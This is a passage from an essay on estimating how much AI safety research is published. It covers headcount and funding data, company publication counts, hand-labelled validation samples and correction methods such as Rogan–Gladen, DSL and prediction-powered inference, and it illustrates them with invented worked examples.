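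Headcounts depend on definitions as much as paper counts do. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports an estimate by Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm that searched LinkedIn, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3% of their more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of them, about three times as many as in the early version of the forum list. Glass.ai deliberately counted broadly, including security staff, fellows on temporary contracts and even people who report bugs for a reward, whereas the forum list was meant to cover teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability.

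OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Mint that the estimate was too low, but none gave its own figure. Anthropic said safety was part of the work of all its key teams. If that is right, no headcount based on job titles can be accurate, and a reorganisation that merged a safety team into a product team would look like a cut in safety staff.

### Organisations and funding

The LessWrong dataset that supplied the arXiv series also tracks organisations and grants. It records 24 new organisations in 2024, more than in any other year, and seven in 2025. These figures do not independently support the headcount, because the dataset's author found new organisations through an analysis of field growth on another forum, apparently the same analysis that the headcount comes from. The author also researched recent years more thoroughly than early ones, so part of the rise reflects better records.

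The dataset lists $764 million in individual grants:

| Period | Grants recorded | Papers in the combined arXiv search |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2021 | about $59 million | |
| 2022–2023 | about $242 million | 1,317 |
| 2024–2025 | about $335 million | 6,004 |

Between the last two periods, grants rose 38% while papers rose 4.6-fold. But papers take time to produce, and the growth rates are much closer if we allow a two-year delay. Grants roughly quadrupled from 2020–2021 to 2022–2023, close to the growth in papers one period later.

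This match deserves little weight. Only about one in six of the Tracker's papers from 2026 has a link to a known safety organisation or funder, so grants can't have paid for most of the growth. The dollar figures also combine announced budgets, such as the British government's £100 million, with payments, which make up most of the philanthropic entries. Payments can be much smaller than promises. The FTX Future Fund pledged about $160 million at its launch, but the dataset includes only $18.7 million in traceable grants to AI safety from before the fund collapsed in 2022.

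Funding is even less useful for checking a single topic. The dataset has only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, a subject with 657 arXiv papers in 2025 alone. University salaries, company budgets and general-support grants paid for most of that research, but the dataset doesn't list them under interpretability. It also keeps investments separate from grants, so the total excludes a $50 million investment in Goodfire, an interpretability start-up.

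### What AI companies publish

The companies that build the most capable models also do a lot of safety research. A count of their publications may not track how much research they do, because they choose what to publish and those choices can change.

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams found 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They checked the companies' websites and searched arXiv for papers with a safety term in the title and a first author at one of the companies. The arXiv search would miss a paper if its title contained none of the safety terms or if the company's researcher was not the first author.

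Of the 80 papers, 39% were about better use of human feedback and 24% about mechanistic interpretability. None were about AI control or about risks from several AI systems interacting. The companies may still have studied these subjects without publishing their work. Delaney and colleagues suggest that a company might keep research to itself because competitors could use it, because publishing a defence could help attackers get around it, or because writing a paper is a lot of work.

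*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covered five companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, mostly from OpenAlex. A search for words such as "safety", "bias" and "evaluation" cut this number roughly in half. A language model then removed about two-thirds of the rest, leaving 1,178 papers on safety and reliability.

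Many papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each one among them. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper. This guards against growth that comes only from more collaboration, since a paper with authors at five companies still adds up to one. Dividing the credit reduced the companies' count of safety papers from 383 to 255. Strauss and colleagues put safety at 16% of the companies' research and 12% of the universities', although the totals in one of their tables imply 20% and 14%.

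They also found that OpenAlex contained no papers from Anthropic, so anyone who relied on the database alone would have concluded that Anthropic did no research. They added papers from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI, but the dataset still lacks a proper record of OpenAI's 2022 paper that applied RLHF to GPT-3, one of the most cited in the field.

The number of published papers on generative AI fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues mention that DeepMind may be holding back papers for competitive reasons, and that it has moved from pure research towards building its Gemini models. Both explanations seem plausible, but output also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, and universities have much less reason to keep results secret. A fault in the data could explain the decline at both companies and universities.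 The AI Index, which also uses OpenAlex, found a spike that same year in papers whose authors' countries were unknown. If OpenAlex also failed to record authors' institutions, a search by institution would miss those papers.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's website since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021 and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's. A language model classified each item as safety or not from its title alone. Safety's share fell at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind.

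The fall at Anthropic surprised Finke, but a commenter on the forum version of the post pointed out that the count had left out Anthropic's separate website for alignment research. If the company moved technical safety posts to that site, its main blog would show a falling share even if the research hadn't changed. Finke accepted the point and planned to include the site in a new version.

DeepMind's index of papers starts only in 2023, so it can't show whether safety's share was higher or lower in the company's first 13 years. The late start is especially a problem when comparing companies. Finke's series for OpenAI covers ten years and averages about six posts a year, while the DeepMind series covers three years and averages nearly 80 papers a year. A front-page post also represents a very different amount of work from an index entry.

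Another commenter objected that the leading companies publish little of the research that makes their language models more capable, so the denominator is missing most of what they do. This objection applies to every share of this kind. Suppose a company completes 20 safety projects and 80 others every year. At first it publishes three-quarters of each, and safety makes up 20% of its papers. Later it still publishes 15 safety papers a year but only 15 others, to keep its methods from competitors. Safety's share rises to 50%, although nobody at the company has changed what they work on.

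## Hand-labelled samples and how to correct a count with them

To estimate how many safety papers were published each year, people have to read and label a sample of that year's papers, including some that the counting method did not flag. A few hundred labels a year are enough to correct a count and give it a margin of error. Citations and headcounts can show that a count has grown suspiciously fast, but they can't show the correct number.

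Medical researchers often leave the unflagged cases unchecked too. Walter notes in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited* that studies of screening tests usually confirm the diagnosis only for people who tested positive.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

The readers need a written definition before they start. It should include examples from several years and a rule for papers that are only partly about safety. They can test it on papers outside the final sample and revise it, but after that it has to stay the same for every year.

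The next step is to save a copy of the corpus and have a computer draw two random samples for each year, one from the flagged papers and one from the unflagged papers. With a single random sample, readers would waste most of their time on papers that aren't about safety. If 3% of papers are about safety, a random sample of 700 would include only about 21 safety papers.

Readers should get the papers in random order, with the years mixed. If they read 2020 first and 2025 last, they may become stricter or more lenient, and this would look like a change in the research. It also helps to hide the year, venue and authors where possible, as well as whether the instrument flagged the paper. Someone who knows that a paper comes from Anthropic, or that a classifier has already accepted it, will probably be more likely to call it safety research.

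Two people label each paper independently, then discuss their disagreements or ask a third person to decide. The agreement they report should be calculated from their original labels.

None of these papers should have been used to tune the query or prompt. When ETO used a language model to find papers on chip design and on large language models, its staff labelled a small set of papers while writing the prompts, then drew and labelled a separate, larger random sample for the evaluation.

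### Measuring agreement between readers

The percentage of papers on which two readers agree can be misleading for a rare topic, because they will agree on most papers just by saying no. Suppose two people label the same 1,000 randomly drawn papers, with these invented results:

| | Second reader: safety | Second reader: not safety |
|---|---|---|
| First reader: safety | 15 | 15 |
| First reader: not safety | 15 | 955 |

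They agree on 97% of the papers, but each reader accepted 30 papers and they have only 15 of these in common.

Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the readers would agree if each accepted the same number of papers but chose them at random. In the example, both would accept 0.03 × 0.03 of the papers and reject 0.97 × 0.97, so chance agreement is 94.2%. Kappa is therefore (0.97 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942), or about 0.48. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. ETO's 75% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.4, if safety articles made up 31% of the articles that two people labelled.

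Kappa also depends on how common the topic is. Two readers who make mistakes at the same rates will get a lower kappa on unflagged papers, where safety papers are rare, than on flagged ones. It is therefore best to publish all four numbers in the table alongside kappa for each year. Lower agreement on the older papers could mean whoever wrote the definition was thinking mainly of recent work.

### A worked correction

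Suppose a corpus has 10,000 papers a year, and a keyword query flags 300 of them in 2020 and 1,200 in 2025. For each year, people read 200 flagged and 500 unflagged papers. All the numbers are invented.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged papers | 300 | 1,200 |
| Safety papers among the 200 flagged papers read | 160 (80%) | 180 (90%) |
| Estimated safety papers among all flagged papers | 240 | 1,080 |
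| Unflagged papers | 9,700 | 8,800 |
| Safety papers among the 500 unflagged papers read | 5 (1.0%) | 2 (0.4%) |
| Estimated safety papers among all unflagged papers | 97 | 35 |
| Estimated safety papers in the corpus | 337 | 1,115 |

The raw count rose fourfold, but the estimated number of safety papers rose only 3.3-fold. The raw count overstates growth because recall rose from 71% (240 of 337) to 97% (1,080 of 1,115). Checking only the flagged papers would have given 4.5-fold growth (from 240 to 1,080), which is even further from the corrected figure.

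To estimate recall, each sample has to be scaled up to the size of its group before the two are combined. For 2020, the readers read two-thirds of the flagged papers but only about a twentieth of the unflagged ones. They found 165 safety papers, 160 of which the query had flagged. Without scaling, these counts would put recall at 97% in that year too, which is an overestimate because they leave out a much larger share of the unflagged safety papers.

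The margin of error comes from the same figures. If a group contains M papers, and people read n of them and find that a proportion q are about safety, the standard error of the group's estimated total is about

M × √(q × (1 − q) / n).

For 2020, this gives standard errors of about 8 papers for the flagged group and 43 for the unflagged group. For 2025, it gives about 25 for each. The standard error of each year's total is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, which is about 44 papers (13%) for 2020 and 36 papers (3%) for 2025. The growth factor therefore has a standard error of about 13% and a rough 95% interval from 2.5 to 4.3. The raw count's fourfold growth is inside this interval, so the sample suggests that the raw count exaggerates growth but doesn't prove it.

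The five missed papers found for 2020 account for about 91% of the variance of the growth estimate (calculated on a logarithmic scale, as is usual for ratios). Each of the five represents 19.4 papers in the corpus, because the readers saw 500 of 9,700. If they had found three, the growth estimate would have been 3.7-fold, and if they had found eight, it would have been 2.8-fold. The usual formula for a standard error is also unreliable with counts this small. An exact calculation shows that five out of 500 is compatible with about 30 to 225 missed papers in the corpus.

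Readers' mistakes are magnified in the same way. If readers wrongly accept one off-topic paper in 200, they will mistake two or three of the 500 for safety papers, which would add about 48 papers to the 2020 total. They should therefore recheck every unflagged paper they accepted, preferably in full text, and some that they rejected.

### Where to spend the labelling effort

As the table shows for the same invented corpus, reading more flagged papers hardly improves the estimate, even though most of them are on topic.

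| Labelling plan | Papers read | Rough 95% interval for growth |
|---|---|---|
| 200 flagged and 500 unflagged papers from each year | 1,400 | 2.5 to 4.3 |
| Every flagged paper, and 500 unflagged papers from each year | 2,500 | 2.6 to 4.3 |
| The original plan plus 1,100 more unflagged papers from 2020 | 2,500 | 2.8 to 3.9 |
| 100 flagged papers from each year, 1,000 unflagged from 2020 and 200 unflagged from 2025 | 1,400 | 2.7 to 4.1 |
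| The original plan, with half of the unflagged papers from 2020 drawn from a group of likely misses | 1,400 | 2.8 to 3.9 |

The last plan first divides the unflagged papers from 2020 into likely misses and the rest. A much broader keyword list or a classifier with a very low threshold could do this. I assumed that a group of 1,000 likely misses contains 90 of the 97 missed papers, with the other seven spread among the remaining 8,700. Reading 250 papers from each group and scaling up each group's count separately narrows the interval as much as reading 1,100 extra papers would.

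The readers can't skip the 8,700 less likely papers, because the broader list may also be missing older vocabulary. Most samples of 250 from that group would contain no safety papers. If a sample did contain one, it would represent about 35 papers and noticeably change the total, so even this plan depends partly on luck.

Comparing two instruments gives an estimate of the total number of safety papers, but it doesn't replace reading unflagged papers. Suppose a query finds 240 safety papers and a classifier finds 200, with 160 in common. The query found 80% of the classifier's papers, so if the two miss papers independently, its recall is 80% and the true total is 300. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking some animals and counting how many turn up in a second catch. But a query and a classifier both tend to miss papers with unusual wording, so the estimated total will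 usually be too low. This is probably worst for the early years, when more of the wording was unusual.

### The Rogan–Gladen formula

When an instrument's error rates are available but a fresh sample is not, the standard correction comes from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). In that paper, Rogan and Gladen showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of how common a disease is.

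The correction follows from the identity for flagged papers. If p is the flagged share of the corpus, then

p = s × r + (1 − s) × f = f + s × (r − f).

Subtracting f from both sides and dividing by r − f gives the true share:

s = (p − f) / (r − f).

In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues apply the formula to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. A separate study had found that the test detected 94.1% of infections and wrongly gave a positive result to one of 32 uninfected people. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Without that false positive, the estimate would have been 5.7%. AI safety papers are also rare in most corpora, so a corrected count can depend just as heavily on how a few off-topic papers in the validation set are classified.

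The formula cannot be used if r equals f, because the instrument then flags safety papers and other papers equally often. If r and f are close, the estimate is very uncertain.

The correction also gives wrong answers if the error rates come from an unrepresentative sample. Correcting ETO's flagged share of 2.5% with the error rates reconstructed from its validation set gives a true share of about minus 16%. A negative share is obviously wrong, but a less extreme mismatch between the sample and the papers being counted would give an incorrect share that looks believable.

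The most serious mistake in estimating growth is using the same error rates for every year. In the worked example, recall was 71% and the false-positive rate was 0.6% in 2020. Using those rates for 2025 as well gives about 1,610 safety papers in that year and apparent growth of 4.8-fold. Using the 2025 rates for both years gives about 6.5-fold. Recall cancels out when it is the same in both years, which leaves a growth factor of (0.12 − f) / (0.03 − f), where f is the false-positive rate. This is never below four, so no constant error rates could give the correct answer of 3.3.

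Edwards and colleagues recommend using separate error rates for each group if the test's accuracy differs between groups. In a paper count, the groups are years. With labelled samples from every year, the formula gives exactly the same totals as the worked correction, 337 and 1,115, so there is little reason to use it. The formula is more useful for correcting someone else's count under a range of plausible error rates, excluding any rates that give impossible shares.

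### Estimating a share without sorting the papers

*A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science* (Hopkins and King, 2010) estimates the proportion of documents in each category from how often words appear, without classifying each document.

As a simplified example, suppose people label some papers and find the word "oversight" in 40% of the safety papers and 2% of the others. If 5.8% of all papers contain the word, safety papers must make up (5.8 − 2) / (40 − 2), or 10%, of the corpus. This is the Rogan–Gladen formula with a word in place of the classifier. Hopkins and King use many combinations of words and find the proportions that best fit all of them.

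Vocabulary drift distorts this estimate too. If the share of safety papers that mention "oversight" rises from 40% to 60% and the estimate still uses the old labels, the estimated safety share rises from 10% to about 15% even though the true share hasn't changed.

King later acknowledged, with Jerzak and Strezhnev in *An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science* (2023), that direct estimation can suffer when the meaning of language changes between the labelled documents and the rest, or when the categories use very similar language. Their version chooses more informative text features and adds a form of matching, a technique for comparing similar items. It performed substantially better across 73 datasets. For a count covering many years, labelling some papers from each year would still be safer than relying on matching to correct for changes in language.

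### Using predictions and labels together

Two more recent methods start with a model's prediction for every paper and use hand labels to estimate how wrong the predictions are, so the predictions don't have to be accurate.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, call their method design-based supervised learning (DSL). It gives every paper a corrected value. For a paper that nobody read, this is simply the prediction. For a paper that people did read, it is

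prediction + (hand label − prediction) / (probability that the paper was chosen for reading).

Applied to 2020 in the worked example, with 1 for safety and 0 for everything else, it gives:

| Papers from 2020 | Number | Corrected value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, not read | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Flagged, read, about safety | 160 | 1 | 160 |
| Flagged, read, not about safety | 40 | −0.5 | −20 |
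| Unflagged, not read | 9,200 | 0 | 0 |
| Unflagged, read, about safety | 5 | 19.4 | 97 |
| Unflagged, read, not about safety | 495 | 0 | 0 |
| All papers | 10,000 | | 337 |

DSL gives the same total as before, but it allows the prediction to be a probability instead of a yes or no. A researcher can also use the corrected values in a regression to see how safety's share varies with year, country and venue at once. If the hand labels also train the model, DSL splits the papers into groups and predicts the labels in each group with a model trained on the other groups, so that no paper's own label influences its prediction.

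DSL requires every paper to have a known, nonzero probability of being read. A team can sample likely misses at a higher rate, as in the last labelling plan, but it can't exclude papers that look irrelevant. Papers that colleagues happened to recommend can't be part of the sample, because nobody knows how likely they were to be chosen. The whole corpus also has to be available when the sample is drawn, so labels from 2020 to 2025 can't correct a count for 2026.

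Egami and colleagues tested DSL on 17 datasets, using 100 hand labels to estimate how common each category was. On a misinformation dataset, the language model flan-ul2 labelled 77.6% of the texts correctly. Category shares estimated from its uncorrected labels were off by 9 percentage points on average, and their 95% intervals contained the true value less than 1% of the time. With DSL, the average bias was close to zero, and the intervals contained the true value 96% of the time.

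The typical error with DSL was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for the 100 hand labels alone, so adding the model's predictions reduced the error about as much as 35 more hand labels would have. On datasets where the model was less accurate, DSL barely reduced the error. DSL removes the bias from a model's labels, but most of the precision still has to come from the hand labels.

Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed prediction-powered inference in 2023. In its simplest form, it adds the average error in a random labelled sample to the predicted share for the whole corpus. In the invented corpus for 2020, the query flags 3% of papers. If people label 700 random papers from that year and find that the query missed seven safety papers and wrongly flagged four, the net undercount is three in 700, or 0.43%. Adding this to the 3% gives an estimated share of 3.43%, or 343 papers.

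With labels for 700 randomly chosen papers and no predictions, the standard error for that year would be about 68 papers. Prediction-powered inference cuts it to about 47. Sampling flagged and unflagged papers separately, as in the worked correction, gives 44 with the same number of labels.

A very poor set of predictions can make the original method less precise than the hand labels alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) addresses this by putting a weight on the predictions. A weight of zero uses only the hand labels, and a weight of one gives the original method. The data determine the best weight, which in this example is about 0.8 and would reduce the standard error from 47 papers to 45.

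The basic method assumes a random sample of labelled papers from the corpus and a model already trained on other data. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) adapts it for people who must use the same set of labels for both training and correction. Zrnic and Candès found that the adapted method consistently gave more precise results than setting aside part of the labels for training, and its intervals varied less.

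### Language models as labellers

A language model can label a whole corpus in a few hours, and it could also label the sample meant for human readers. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how replacing human readers with a model affects researchers' conclusions. "Hacking" here means reaching a wrong conclusion because of the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether deliberately or by accident.

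Researchers took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science datasets and had 18 models produce 13 million labels, using at least five prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a category was more common in one group of texts than in another. One was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour manifestos. Whether safety papers are more common in one year than in another is the same kind of question.

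Baumann and colleagues compared the conclusion from each set of model labels with the one from the human labels. The rate of wrong conclusions ranged from about 31% for the best models to 50% for the smallest, giving equal weight to cases with and without a real difference. GPT-4o, the best model in the study, found a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time.

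Mistakes were most common where the evidence for a difference was borderline. The rise in AI safety papers is far from borderline in most counts, so these results give little reason to doubt that it happened, but more reason to doubt its size. Even when a model found a real difference in the right direction, its estimate was off by 41% to 77% on average, depending on the model. When GPT-4o correctly identified a difference, only 2.7% of its estimates were within 10% of the true size.

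High accuracy did not reliably prevent wrong conclusions. On one task, some labels with an F1 score of 96% still led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time. A comparison between groups depends on whether the errors are spread evenly between them, which an overall accuracy score doesn't measure. A model could label 98% of all papers correctly and still miss most of the safety papers from 2019. High agreement between human labellers didn't predict reliable conclusions from the models either, so a high kappa doesn't justify leaving the labelling to a model.

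The choice of model and prompt can also produce a false finding. In 94% of the cases where no difference existed, at least one combination would have shown a statistically significant one. With only the seven best models, the figure was still about 70%. A researcher who revises a prompt while watching the yearly totals could do this unintentionally. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the models and prompts in advance and reporting the results from all of them.

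They also compared 21 ways of using human labels to reduce the errors. With 100 human labels and no model labels, researchers found false differences about 10% of the time. Mixing human and model labels without a correction produced them 30% to 38% of the time. DSL and a similar method reduced false differences, but missed real ones up to 60 percentage points more often than the uncorrected mixture. On average, 1,000 human labels alone worked best, with an overall error rate of about 20%.

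This seems to conflict with Egami and colleagues' finding that DSL did slightly better than human labels alone. Part of the difference is that Egami and colleagues measured how far the estimates were from the truth, while Baumann and colleagues measured whether a result crossed the threshold for significance. In both studies, uncorrected model labels did badly, and the benefit of adding model labels to a good human-labelled sample was small or negative. For a rare topic, a model is probably most useful for deciding which papers people should read.

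The study tested models that are now old, including GPT-4o and members of the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, so the 31% may not be the error rate of the newer models behind recent safety counts. Larger models did better, although going from 8 to 70 billion parameters in the Llama family reduced the error rate by only 5 percentage points. On the other hand, Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human labellers disagreed. A count of safety papers can't leave such texts out, and they may be the ones that models label least accurately.

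### Disagreements that labels cannot settle

All these corrections assume that the readers' final labels are correct. That is reasonable as far as slips of attention go, because a second reader can catch them. But even near-perfect agreement between readers, with a kappa close to 1, doesn't show that their definition is the right one. ETO says there is "no objectively correct answer" to whether a particular article is AI safety research.

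The choice of definition can matter as much as sampling error. Suppose 30% of the 337 safety papers in 2020 qualify only under a broad definition, compared with 10% of the 1,115 in 2025. A narrower definition would leave about 236 papers in 2020 and 1,004 in 2025, so growth would be 4.3-fold instead of 3.3-fold. Labelling more papers would make both growth figures more precise, but it wouldn't remove the difference between them.

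Abstracts that exaggerate a paper's relevance to safety can mislead human readers as well as models. Reading the full text of a random subset of the sample would show how often this happens and whether it has become more common.

Readers can make their labels useful to people who define AI safety differently by recording more than yes or no. For each paper, they could note the subject, the stated purpose, whether safety is the main topic and whether the work concerns advanced AI systems. Someone who wants to exclude fairness research, or include only work on advanced systems, could then recalculate the total and its margin of error from the same sample.
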